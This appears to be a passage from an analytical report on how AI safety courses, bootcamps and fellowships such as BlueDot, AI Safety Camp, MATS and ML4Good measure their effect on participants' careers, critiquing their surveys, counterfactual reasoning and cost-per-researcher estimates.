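For each aim, 16 of the 19 respondents (46% of everyone enrolled) said they had at least somewhat achieved it. Two people chose the lowest answer each time, and nobody chose the second lowest. Tan and colleagues suggest that some students struggled because they knew little machine learning, found the schedule too compressed or had wanted to code. Another possibility is that two people read the scale backwards, which would matter in a survey this small.

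None of the questions were about the size of AI risk or students' career plans, and none measured what students could do. A student who has watched a clear lecture on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system, may feel able to test for it but not know where to start with a real system. Self-ratings can be a poor guide to test results, as they were for the managers in Nimon and colleagues' study before their leadership course.

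Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quiz students before and after the course or have the final reports graded blind. They plan to add both. Quizzes would be especially useful because students wrote the reports in groups, and one member might have done most of the work on a good report.

*The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-credit introduction to AI at the University of Texas at Austin, with 14 sessions, one of them on alignment and existential threats. At the end, about 150 people rated their current abilities and, from memory, their abilities before the course. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I can list five examples of AI" was 1.37 points higher for the end of the course than for before it, the largest increase of the ten statements. The staff could have tested this directly by asking people to list five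 examples at the start and again at the end. All ten statements were about things the course was meant to teach, so the survey also lacked an untaught skill for comparison, which would have shown how much people exaggerated their progress.

Students' self-rated knowledge can rise a lot while their opinions and plans hardly change. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) reports surveys from before and after one-day workshops on AI. The effect size was 0.45 for self-rated knowledge and 0.19 for interest in an AI career. The only opinion of AI that changed was how much students worried about jobs, with an effect size of 0.11. By the study's standard, effects under 0.3 are small. A full term gives students more time to reconsider their careers than a single day does. But even students who master the subject will change their plans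 only if they prefer safety work to the alternatives, and they may learn enough to decide against it.

### Credit and attendance

The Texas course gave the same lectures to students taking it for credit and to auditors, so it shows how far credit can raise a survey's response rate. It enrolled 132 undergraduates for credit and about 650 auditors, mostly university staff, faculty and graduate students. The final survey counted towards the undergraduates' grades, and about three quarters of them answered it, compared with roughly 7% of the auditors. Among those who answered, 87% of the undergraduates and 63% of the auditors said they had engaged with more than half of the material. The real gap in engagement was probably wider, since auditors who had given up early had little reason to answer. Some of the gap may reflect the auditors' full-time jobs rather than the lack of credit.

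Most students in Barak's Harvard course seem to have finished it. They produced about 23 final projects, mostly in groups of two to four, which is roughly what a class of 70 would produce if almost everyone stayed. Technical fellowships have typically kept only about half of their participants. But only half of Barak's class answered the career questions. Giving students a mark for completing an anonymous survey would probably have brought in answers from nearly everyone.

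Bored students leave a fellowship before the final survey, but those in a course taken for credit are still there to answer it. Two programmes that change students equally could therefore publish quite different averages, with the course looking worse.

*Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, reports on a French non-profit's accredited AI safety courses at three leading universities and its two ten-day bootcamps. Of 40 students on the accredited courses, five (13%) were looking to build their skills in the field. Of 36 bootcamp participants, 16 (44%) were "highly involved". The organisers say the university course was not very efficient at engaging people, partly because students could not find safety internships in France. Part of the difference may also come from who enrolled, since people who give up ten days to live in a rented lodge and study AI safety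 are likely to have been keener from the start. The bootcamps were also more intensive, and the two counts use different definitions of success.

### Students who did not choose the subject

Even when an elective keeps nearly all of its students, their answers can reveal little about students in general, because they chose to take it. On Harvard's evaluation, students could tick more than one reason for enrolling. Twenty-two ticked "elective" and 14 ticked a degree or department requirement. The 14 may have been less interested in AI safety than the others, but they could presumably have met the requirement with another course, and this one assigned homework in August. Harvard did not publish the two groups' answers separately.

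Students who encounter AI safety in a course on another subject are a better guide to how uninterested people react to it. An instructor who writes under the name dvd taught AI as one topic in global politics courses at an urban public university in the United States in 2026. The students had nearly finished a project with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had done readings and attended lectures on AI risk. All of them submitted their views in writing before class, so the instructor also heard from those less likely to speak up.

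Most students firmly rejected the idea that AI could go "rogue", arguing that it does nothing until someone prompts it and so has no goals of its own. Many suspected that companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms. But many also expected AI to take the jobs they were hoping for, and they wanted to slow its use so that people had time to adapt. They might have reported about as much worry about AI as students in a safety fellowship, so a survey would need to ask about loss of control specifically to show how much the two groups differed.

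dvd's account is an impression of the general view, without counts or a survey from before the readings. The students were also mostly non-technical, so they differed from Barak's in more than their interest in the subject. Another instructor at a state university replied that some students there had found the arguments for existential risk convincing, though many were sceptical. Geoff Anders's undergraduates also became more worried in 2011, though he had set out to persuade them.

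Grades can also make students agree with their teacher. dvd's students accepted the difference between narrow and general intelligence because "the guy who grades the exam says so". This pressure makes their rejection of rogue AI more believable, since they gave it under their own names. A class that reported growing concern to a lecturer known to be worried about AI would be harder to interpret.

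If a university made an AI safety course compulsory, surveys at the first and last sessions would show how ordinary students' views changed. At Harvard, the class would probably start much less concerned about extinction than the audience at Soares's talk. However, if everyone took the course in the same term, there would be no comparison group, so AI news could still account for the change. The university could avoid this by teaching half the year group in autumn and half in spring, and surveying both halves in December.

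An oversubscribed elective could instead assign its seats by lottery. Barak's staff could have set a minimum standard for homework zero, chosen students at random from everyone who met it, and sent the same survey in December to those not chosen. Both groups would have been equally keen on average and would have followed the same news, so a difference in their plans would be good evidence of the course's effect on people who wanted to take it. That difference would not show how the course would affect dvd's students, few of whom would have entered the lottery.

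## From 5% to 37% working on AI safety after the 2022 alignment course

The 2022 alignment course followed EA Cambridge's 2021 round. In *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), BlueDot Impact reports that the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37% in about two years.

Dewi Erwan and Jamie Bernardi ran the course, using Richard Ngo's curriculum. They received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. The course cost roughly £440 per student to run. BlueDot Impact estimates that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. By 2024, it counted 123 who were working on it roughly full time.

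The published 37% is slightly too high, since 123 is 36% of 342. Dividing by about 330 would give 37%, so BlueDot may have excluded a few people who turned down their places or made a mistake.

### Two ways of counting

BlueDot based the 5% figure on the application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in AI safety and career plans. For the 37% figure, it searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs that each person's work was motivated by AI safety. It also sent alumni a survey in January 2024.

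BlueDot had more material for the second count, which made it easier to find people working on AI safety. For example, a doctoral student who mentioned only "robust computer vision" on the form might have looked like an ordinary machine learning researcher in 2022. If the student had written a blog post about alignment by 2024, BlueDot could have counted them as a newcomer to AI safety even though their work had hardly changed.

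Other differences would make the rise look smaller than it was. BlueDot could have missed people who had little online presence and ignored the survey, and only the later figure is defined as roughly full-time work. BlueDot did not publish the survey's response rate or a rule for what counts as AI safety work, so it is unclear whether someone on a three-month research fellowship would count.

These problems probably don't explain most of the rise. Even if BlueDot had missed ten people at the start and wrongly included twelve at the end, the share would still have risen from 8% to 32%. BlueDot could have avoided most of the doubt by taking both figures from the same LinkedIn profiles, which usually show when each job began.

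One strength of these figures is that BlueDot calculated them out of everyone it offered a place, including people who dropped out or ignored the survey. Most of the surveys from other courses leave those people out.

BlueDot calls all 123 "graduates", but some may barely have attended. It says that in 2022 it had no idea who came to each session or did the readings. The average drop-out rate on its March 2024 course was 17% (Jones, 2024, *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*). If the 2022 course had the same rate, and drop-outs entered the field as often as everyone else, about 18 of the 105 newcomers had dropped out.

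### What the newcomers wanted beforehand

Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said on their application forms that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot says that the course helped these people find good roles sooner and do better work in them, but does not claim that it caused them to enter the field.

Bernardi wrote about this problem in *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* (2024), three months before BlueDot published the result. His remark about participants' existing interest comes from the same piece. He concludes that "you'll never know the counterfactual of which steps they took because of your course", and adds that most participants had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied.

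Jones informally checked on a few of the people BlueDot had rejected for its March 2024 course and found that some had entered AI safety or were seriously trying to. He gives no numbers, but concludes that BlueDot should probably have accepted them. Their progress also shows that keen applicants can get into the field without the course.

BlueDot also doesn't say how many of the people who stayed out of the field had wanted to enter it. Of the 324 participants who were not already working on AI safety, 105 (32%) went on to do so. The table shows how the entry rate would vary with the number who had no plans to work in the field at the start.

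| Participants without AI safety plans | Share of them who entered | Share of those with plans who entered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 31% |
| 100 | 20% | 38% |
| 150 | 13% | 49% |

If only 50 people had no plans to enter the field, they entered it more often than those who had plans, which would suggest that something changed their minds after they applied. If 150 had no plans, prior intention strongly predicted who entered. BlueDot has the application forms and could publish how many people had plans and how many didn't.

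BlueDot says the other 20 newcomers had expressed no interest in an AI safety career. Some intended to do something else, but others had not planned their careers. A student without a career plan who signs up for a course on AI alignment already has some interest in the subject, and might well have considered working on it later anyway.

BlueDot believes that "most of the 20", which could mean as few as 11, would not be working in AI safety without the course, but it gives the number as 20 in its conclusion. It based this judgement on what the 20 had planned in January 2022, what they did afterwards and how they answered the survey. Lam and Valencia's study of graduate students suggests that people are bad at imagining what would have happened to them otherwise, so the survey answers may be weak evidence of the course's effect.

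The course may also be why some of the 85 work on AI safety. Many people who tentatively plan a career change never make it. If one in ten of the 85 would have given up without the course, it accounts for another eight or nine people.

### Field growth

AI safety was growing quickly at the time, so more people would have entered it even without the course. McAleese (2022) estimated in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* that about 400 people worked full-time in the field in September 2022. By 2025 the field had over a thousand people, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. If the field grew at a steady rate from January 2022 to 2025, it had about 320 people in January 2022 and 600 in January 2024.

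The field therefore nearly doubled, while the number of participants working in it rose almost sevenfold. This difference is weaker evidence for the course's effect than it appears, because the people most likely to fill the roughly 280 new jobs were those who already wanted one in early 2022, and many of them had applied for this course.

Suppose there were 900 such people in the world, including the 324 participants who were not yet in the field, and they all had an equal chance of getting one of the new posts. The expected number of participants to enter would be:

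324 / 900 × 280 ≈ 101

That estimate assumes the course had no effect, and it is almost exactly the 105 that BlueDot found. If there were 2,000 such people, the expected number would be about 45, and much more of the rise could be due to the course. Nobody knows how many people wanted to enter the field in 2022, so growth could account for nearly all of the rise or less than half of it.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between BlueDot's two counts, could also explain why some of the 20 without AI safety plans changed direction. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to the surge of interest in large language models, but thinks the field would have grown much less without active recruitment and training.

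In a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, over 60% of several hundred people in the field named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path. This makes it hard to believe that such projects have no effect. But the survey covered only people who had entered the field, and the projects could include careers advice and events as well as courses.

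### Other programmes the participants attended

The newcomers could have gone through several other programmes in those two years. BlueDot Impact says on the page for its current *Technical AI Safety* course that alumni have gone on to eight fellowships and training programmes, including MATS, ARENA and SPAR. BlueDot has not published how many of the 105 newcomers attended one.

A person may have needed the course to get into the MATS fellowship, and MATS to get a job in AI safety. The organisers of both could then truthfully say that this person would not be working in the field without them, although the field has gained only one worker.

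Participants had often been influenced before they applied, too. BlueDot relied entirely on word of mouth in its early days. By March 2024 it had started to advertise, but 60% of the people it accepted had still come through a recommendation, including 15% from 80,000 Hours and 20% from the wider effective altruism community. A friend who recommends a course on AI safety may also recommend books, events and jobs.

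### Cost per person

At £440 each, 342 students cost about £150,000. This is £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers, or £7,500 for each of the 20 without prior plans. A more general formula is:

cost per added worker = £150,000 / (20*a* + 85*b*)

Here *a* is the share of the 20 who entered the field because of the course, and *b* is the corresponding share of the 85.

| *a* | *b* | Workers added | Cost of each |
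|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 105 | £1,400 |
| 100% | 0% | 20 | £7,500 |
| 75% | 10% | 23.5 | £6,400 |
| 50% | 0% | 10 | £15,000 |
| 25% | 0% | 5 | £30,000 |

The £1,400 figure is far too low because it counts every newcomer as a result of the course, including 85 people who already wanted to enter the field. The £7,500 figure is more reasonable, but still depends on BlueDot being right about all 20 and excludes any value from helping the 85 start sooner.

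80,000 Hours makes a more cautious assumption across BlueDot's work as a whole: that the courses made each alumnus now in the field around 10% more likely to join, which it counts as a tenth of a career each. On that assumption, the 2022 course would have added about ten people to the field, at a cost of £14,000 each. The 10% is a guess, but it shows how easily a different assumption could halve BlueDot's estimate of 20.

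These figures exclude the participants' own time and whatever MATS and other programmes later spent on the same people. At the time, BlueDot's courses took about five hours a week for two to three months, so 342 people who did all the work would have spent at least 13,700 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work. At £20 an hour, that time would be worth more than the whole budget.

Still, the course was cheap enough that it could have been good value if only five people entered the field because of it. Even £30,000 is probably less than a year's pay for many of those who entered.

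### Entry and acceleration

If the course only helped the 85 to start sooner, its benefit to them is the extra time they spent in the field, which a head count can't measure. Let *N*₁(*t*) be the number of participants working in the field *t* years after the course began, and *N*₀(*t*) the number who would have been working in it without the course. Over *T* years, the benefit is:

extra years of work = ∫₀ᵀ [*N*₁(*t*) − *N*₀(*t*)] d*t*

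BlueDot measured *N*₁ only at the start and after about two years, so the result doesn't show when people entered in between. It also gives no information about *N*₀.

Suppose all 85 started work in January 2023 and would otherwise have started that July. The course would have added 42 years of work, but a count in January 2024 would find the same number of people in the field as if the course had never happened. If the course had instead moved their start from February 2024 to December 2023, the same count would find 85 more people because of it, although it would have added only 14 years of work.

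If the course's only effect were to start people in AI safety work six months sooner, it would cost about £3,500 per extra year of work. If they started three months sooner, it would cost about £7,100.

Whether starting sooner matters as much as bringing in new people depends on how much more valuable early work is. If a year of research is worth the same whenever it happens, 42 extra years amount to one or two full careers, far less than 20 new people could contribute. The Center for AI Safety's cost model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay. On that assumption, starting a career six months earlier makes the whole career worth about 12% more, which for 85 people would equal about ten extra careers.

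BlueDot could find most of the real start dates on LinkedIn. To estimate when people would have started without the course, it would also need start dates for similar people who did not take it. It has published neither set of dates, and its evidence that the course led people to start sooner is that alumni said so in the survey.

### Attendance and projects

BlueDot Impact has published much more about how its later courses ran than about what their students did afterwards. In its review of 2023, it says the impact of its courses depends on alumni taking action after they finish. But the review mainly covers new courses, better software and student testimonials, and gives no figure for how many alumni changed careers.

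Between BlueDot's March and June 2024 courses, attendance at the eighth session fell from 71% to 67%, perhaps because BlueDot had added an extra week. The share of participants who submitted a project rose from 17% in February 2023 to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June. The share who submitted a high-quality project rose from 15% in March to 28% in June, according to Jones. Some of this increase could reflect a change in marking, because BlueDot formally hired project judges for the first time in June.

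Jones acknowledges that these figures are proxies. To measure impact directly, BlueDot would need to know whether graduates were doing useful work and how much BlueDot had contributed to it, and many graduates need further training before they can do much. The proxies can also mislead. Some of the strongest participants in March 2024 already held senior roles and skipped the project because they were effectively doing one at work, so a course full of such people might look worse than a course full of students with more free time.

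Jones also rated the June course as only "okay" at motivating people, because participants often failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks. Jones based this impression on interviews, projects and conversations with facilitators.

### The claim of 25% within six months

BlueDot Impact now says on its home page that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. On that page, BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates the figure covers or explain how it counted them. Its other recent figures are hard to reconcile with the 25%.

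| Source | People | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 342 offered places | 123 working roughly full time on AI safety after about two years | 36% |
| BlueDot, job advert, 2025 | about 5,000 trained | around 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" | 20% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | over 7,000 reached | nearly 1,000 in full-time AI safety roles | 14% |
| BlueDot, technical course page, November 2026 | over 10,000 trained | "100s" working on making AI go well | below 10% |
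| BlueDot, home page, November 2026 | graduates, number not given | "impactful roles" within six months | 25% |

Some of these differences are expected. The 5,000 people in BlueDot Impact's job advert included biosecurity students, and many of the people it has trained since then had only recently finished. "100s" may also be loose wording. But if the 25% applied to all 10,000 people, it would mean 2,500 impactful roles. BlueDot Impact thinks about that many people are working full time on making AI go well, so the 25% must cover fewer people or a wider range of jobs.

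BlueDot's 25% is a share of "graduates", which may mean only people who finish the course. If two thirds finish, which is about the share who attended the eighth session in June 2024, 25% of graduates would be 17% of those who started. The share could be lower still if BlueDot surveyed graduates and counted only those who replied.

BlueDot Impact was already using the same 25% figure in March 2026. Many people have finished a course since then, some too recently to have had six months to find a job. BlueDot may have recalculated the figure and got the same result, or its home page may still show the old one.

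The 25% may also partly reflect whom BlueDot admits. In 2024 staff scored applicants partly on their "path to impact", meaning how they expected to contribute. Jones found that applicants with the top rating were no more likely than others to attend regularly or submit a high-quality project. He didn't test whether they were more likely to get a job in AI safety, but people with a clear plan for entering the field presumably are, and admitting them would raise the placement rate.

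Six months have now passed since people finished a course in May 2026. BlueDot could make the claim much easier to assess by publishing data on everyone who started that course: how many already worked in the field when it began, how many wanted to, and what jobs they had taken by November.

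## Alumni follow-ups from bootcamps and research fellowships

Many students who finish an introductory fellowship go on to a bootcamp or a research fellowship before they look for a job. MATS, a research fellowship, strongly recommends that applicants first complete AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that BlueDot ran. Bootcamps and research fellowships have published more about their alumni than most introductory courses have.

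The later programmes are so selective that their success rates are a poor guide to introductory courses. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants. The student group at UBC accepted more than half of its applicants. Suppose 100 people take an introductory course, five of them win places at MATS, and four of those five are working in AI safety two years later. The success rate for these five MATS participants is 80%, but the four who succeeded are only 4% of the introductory class.

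### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams that work on a research project with a mentor. Its organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess its impact. In January 2024, Holton and Yagudin estimated for Arb that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

Arb surveyed people from every camp and got 24 responses, about 10% of all participants. Because the most and least satisfied people are the most likely to answer such surveys, Arb also looked up what 101 participants from three online camps had published before and after the camp. It did not count the camp project, or any work that followed from it, when identifying newcomers to the field.

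| Measure | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Have published on AI or AI safety | 48 of 101 | 48% |
| Published for the first time after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| Of those, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 8% |
| Said the camp was pivotal in starting alignment research | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| The same four, as a share of all participants | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

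Holton and Yagudin preferred the 8% figure to the more impressive 48%. The 1.6% figure is almost certainly too low, because it is correct only if the camp changed nobody's career among the 225 people who did not answer.

The 8% is based on only eight people, so chance alone could put the figure anywhere between about 4% and 15%. Arb may also have picked the wrong eight. Its count would include a student with no research experience who had planned for years to work on AI safety, but not a machine learning researcher who switched to safety because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin warn that the camp draws people who are already interested, so those who seem to have moved into the field because of it may not have needed it. In the survey, another eight of the 24 said the camp had nudged them towards safety research but that they were already heading there.

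Holton had expected virtually all participants to be on their way into the field already, and was surprised to find several clear examples of people who had changed direction. But Arb had a conflict of interest, because both of its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in the community. They and the camp's organisers could comment on the assessment before publication, although Arb describes Holton's investigation as independent. Leech was also one of the handful of respondents to Arb's survey who said the camp had been pivotal, and the assessment presents him as a typical researcher produced by it.

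Arb calculated the cost of each new researcher as:

cost per new researcher = annual budget / (participants × share who become researchers because of the camp)

The organisers had proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed about 100 participants. The table extends Arb's calculation to the lowest and highest shares someone might defend.

| Share who become researchers because of the camp | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
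|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | $38,000 | $188,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 21% | $2,900 | $14,000 |

Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 pairs the small budget with the 5% rate and the large budget with the 10% rate. This pairing makes sense if a better-funded camp would change twice as many careers. Otherwise, the full range of $6,000 to $60,000 is a fairer summary.

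Holton and Yagudin compare these costs with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays people an average of $53,000 a year while they learn research skills. The camp looks cheap by comparison, but someone who leaves it wanting to do research may well need one of these grants next, in which case the two costs should be added.

In the discussion of the assessment, Arb tried to convert its result into the research years used in the Center for AI Safety's cost model, and first got 333 research years per million dollars. A reader pointed out that, with the Center's 20% annual discount, even an endless career is worth only five years of research today. Arb revised its figure to about 75 and thought a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve that. The result would still be about twice the Center's estimate of 19 for ML Safety Scholars, but it depends on Arb's guess that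 the camp was responsible for 5–10% of participants becoming researchers.

### What MATS alumni thought would have happened

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together, the two groups make up 78% of respondents, or about 56 people. That would be 36% of all alumni of those programmes if none of the non-respondents were doing such work.

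The 29% doing independent research had not necessarily secured long-term work in the field. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. In the discussion of Arb's assessment, MATS reported that 63% of its past participants had applied for funding to continue as independent researchers straight after the programme, and that 85% of those applicants had received it. So more than half of its alumni went directly from one funded research period to another. Whether they still counted as working in the field a year later would depend partly on how much funders gave.

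The survey also asked alumni what they thought would have happened without MATS, and 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. This is presumably 78% of those who had published something, since only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research.

"Possibly" and "probably" are very different answers. Someone who says a paper possibly would not have happened may think it quite likely that they would have written it anyway. Suppose "possibly" means a 30% chance that the publication would not exist without MATS, and "probably" means a 75% chance. The share of publications that MATS was responsible for is then:

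share due to MATS = 0.30 × (share answering "possibly") + 0.75 × (share answering "probably")

| Answered "possibly" | Answered "probably" | Published total | Share due to MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 10% | 78% | 28% |
| 39% | 39% | 78% | 41% |
| 10% | 68% | 78% | 54% |

This range would be much narrower if MATS had published the two answers separately. Other people would assign different numbers to the two words, but no reasonable reading of them gives a share as high as 78%.

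The question also doesn't measure whether MATS added research to the field. A paper that someone writes with a mentor they met at MATS would not exist in the same form without the programme, but the same person might have spent those months writing a different paper that was just as good. MATS would need to ask whether alumni would have published anything comparable without the programme. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which people can write without joining a fellowship.

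MATS's main goal is to speed up people's entry into the field. In the survey, 10% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. These figures are modest given that goal, but they cover only publications. MATS could have helped someone find a job sooner without speeding up their papers.

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have been willing to take part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. People willing to do research unpaid were probably keen enough to look for another way into the field. But they may also have been willing because MATS offered something they could not get elsewhere. Of the respondents, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Someone working alone at home would have had neither.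 Willingness to take part unpaid is therefore good evidence of enthusiasm, but weaker evidence that these people would have succeeded without the programme.

The most informative answers came from people who had founded organisations. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. The founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. These respondents know their own histories well, and the Timaeus founder distinguished between making the work happen sooner and making it happen at all. But they had to guess what would have happened without MATS, and gratitude to the programme that introduced them to their colleagues may have influenced their answers.

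MATS also asked whether it had made anything worse. One person said that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Another found the experience slightly negative overall and became less involved in AI safety afterwards. Counting only successful careers would miss both effects.

### The 2025 MATS survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, of which it analysed 106. MATS (2026) doesn't give a response rate. If there were 446 alumni at the time, a figure MATS used elsewhere, the rate would be about 28%, well below that of the first survey.

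The published table doesn't match the written summary beneath it. In the table, 83% to 100% of respondents from each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, or about 95% overall, but the summary gives the range as "50–80%+". The table also shows all 18 respondents from the latest cohort working at a frontier lab (a leading AI developer) and 94% of them working at a safety organisation. It is hard to believe that all 18 had joined a frontier lab, although the categories can overlap, since a person on Anthropic's safety team could count as both.

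The table and the summary also differ on how MATS helped. In the table, the most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The summary says that connections and résumés dominated and that skills were named less often, which is true only if the other answers are added together.

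Neither set of employment figures is safe to use until MATS corrects the page. Even accurate figures would have overstated how well alumni do. MATS describes the respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Almost a third of the respondents came from the eighth cohort, and it was too early to know where they would end up. MATS held its seventh programme in the winter of 2024–25 and its tenth in summer 2026, so the eighth cohort had probably only just finished when the survey went out.

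### ML4Good's impact assessment

ML4Good (2026) offers free, eight-day residential bootcamps for people who want to work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. One track is technical and the other covers governance and strategy. Each bootcamp takes about 20 people, who agree in their applications to complete surveys afterwards. In 2026, prompted by an outside audit of similar programmes, ML4Good published an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application.

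ML4Good's assessment is in some ways more careful than those of better-known programmes. ML4Good gives the response rate for its alumni survey, tries to extrapolate to the people who didn't answer, and states the limitations of its method alongside its headline figure.

As with the 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals survey, the result for all alumni depends on what the organisers assume about people who didn't answer. Organisers can test their assumption with little effort by looking up a random sample of non-respondents online.

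ML4Good also publishes a fully loaded cost per outcome, which includes overheads such as staff time as well as a bootcamp's direct costs. This is more honest than counting only food and accommodation. But this figure, like the £1,400 per newcomer from BlueDot's 2022 course, can be far below the cost of each worker added to the field.

ML4Good decided how to measure success before it sent out the survey, so it could not pick whichever answers turned out best. But it decided this after the bootcamps, when staff may already have known how some alumni were doing. The assessment has no comparison group, although ML4Good aims to include one for its next cohort.

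### Counts from public profiles

Researchers can avoid the problem of unanswered surveys by looking alumni up, but some are hard to find. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who attended one of nine fellowships, most of them in research or policy. About 80% were working in AI safety.

A dataset built from LinkedIn profiles can miss people who have left the field. Clay estimates that this one covers a third to a half of all alumni, because it includes only those who mention the fellowship on their profiles. It contains 218 people from MATS, which has claimed 446 alumni. As one reader pointed out, someone who now works in another industry has less reason to keep MATS on their profile. Very senior people may also have removed it, perhaps to avoid unwanted messages, but there are probably fewer of them.

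The 80% also depends on what counts as AI safety. Several readers were surprised by how high it was, and one asked how Clay had defined the term. Clay replied that there was no formal definition and that the classification involved some "eyeballing". Clay also estimated that about 4.5% of the people in the dataset worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Someone who thinks these labs are the main source of the risk might count those careers against the fellowships.

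Clay found the similarity to MATS's own retention figure encouraging, but it is weak confirmation because MATS supplied a third of the profiles and both methods are likely to miss people who have lost touch with the field.

Kairos counts around 80 former participants in full-time AI safety roles, but doesn't report how many people had taken part. The count is probably conservative in one respect, because Kairos set a fairly high standard for which organisations to include. But SPAR, its largest programme, expects to accept well over 500 people in its current round alone, so the 80 are likely to be a small share of all participants, many of whom have not had time to find a job.

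Kairos believes it was the main influence on a very large fraction of the 80. It points out that its programmes reach people early, that many of the 80 had attended only Kairos programmes, and that it has surveys from before and after. The second point is the most useful because it rules out other courses as an influence on those people, though not friends, books or the news. Kairos has not published the surveys.

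Other evidence from Kairos suggests that the news matters a great deal. Kairos used to expect its most promising participants to take one to three years to start doing valuable work. It now estimates five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency about changing careers. Some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs. If the urgency comes largely from progress in AI, some of these people would presumably have changed careers quickly without Kairos.

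### One person in several totals

In Clay's dataset, 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had attended at least one other fellowship. Eighty had attended one before the fellowship for which Clay included them and 72 had attended one afterwards, so about 13 must have done both. The totals for the nine fellowships add up to 665, 18 more than the number of people, presumably because some appear under two fellowships.

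Clay found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and the bootcamp ARENA. The real overlap is larger, because people often leave less selective programmes off their profiles. One organisation can also count the same person twice, since about 10% of each MATS cohort has attended MATS before.

A reader of Arb's assessment described a typical route. They left a job and spent four months on an AI Safety Camp project while taking BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals course. They then attended MATS and its extension, and have since lived on grants as an independent researcher. AI Safety Camp, BlueDot and MATS could each count this person as a success.

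The same thing happens with organisations. One MATS alumnus credits MATS with the existence of Apollo Research. AI Safety Camp's organisers list two of Apollo's founders and four of its employees among their own alumni. They also list a founder of BlueDot, so the camp could claim some indirect credit for everyone BlueDot has trained.

How much a bootcamp or a fellowship adds to a student's chance of entering the field depends on whether the other could replace it. Suppose the student's chance is 10% with no training. The table shows two ways the programmes might raise it.

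| Chance of entering the field | Each needs the other | Either is nearly enough |
|---|---|---|
| With neither programme | 10% | 10% |
| With the bootcamp only | 20% | 50% |
| With the fellowship only | 20% | 50% |
| With both | 60% | 60% |
| Fall if one programme is removed | 40 points | 10 points |
| Sum of the two falls | 80 points | 20 points |
| Actual effect of both together | 50 points | 50 points |

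In the first case, the organisers of each programme can correctly say that the student's chance would have been 40 points lower without them. Their claims add up to 80 points, but the two programmes together raised the chance by only 50. In the second case, each programme seems to add just 10 points because the other alone would have produced most of the increase. A funder who relied on those figures might close both programmes, which would lower the student's chance by 50 points.

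A standard way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages what a programme adds over every order in which the programmes could arrive. For the bootcamp, *B*, and the fellowship, *F*, it is:

credit for *B* = ½ × [*v*(*B*) − *v*(none)] + ½ × [*v*(*B* and *F*) − *v*(*F*)]

Here *v* is the student's chance of entering the field after attending the programmes in brackets. In the first case, the bootcamp's credit is half of 10 points plus half of 40, or 25 points. In the second, it is half of 40 plus half of 10, which is also 25. The fellowship gets the same credit, so in both cases the total is the true 50 points. The formula needs all four probabilities, but alumni records for people who attended both programmes show only the chance after attending both.

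In the discussion of Holton and Yagudin's assessment, MATS acknowledged that this kind of credit is hard to assign. It suggested judging each programme on how well it prepares people for the next stage of their careers. An organiser of AI Safety Camp objected that careers don't follow a neat sequence. Some people attend the camp more than once, and one person who led a project one year joined someone else's the next. In MATS's 2024 survey, one respondent had gone from MATS to an AI Safety Camp project and had just finished an introductory fellowship on another topic.

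A shared record of who attended which programmes would at least prevent double counting. Kairos is testing a database called Talent Commons, where several organisations share information about participants and job applicants who agree to be included. Kairos hopes organisers will eventually use it to track their programmes' impact. People can opt out at any time, and those who have given up on AI safety will have the least reason to stay in.

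## Comparing participants with similar people who did not attend

To estimate a programme's effect, organisers need to know what happened to similar people who did not take part. Most already have a list of such people, the applicants they rejected.

### An audit of 17 programmes

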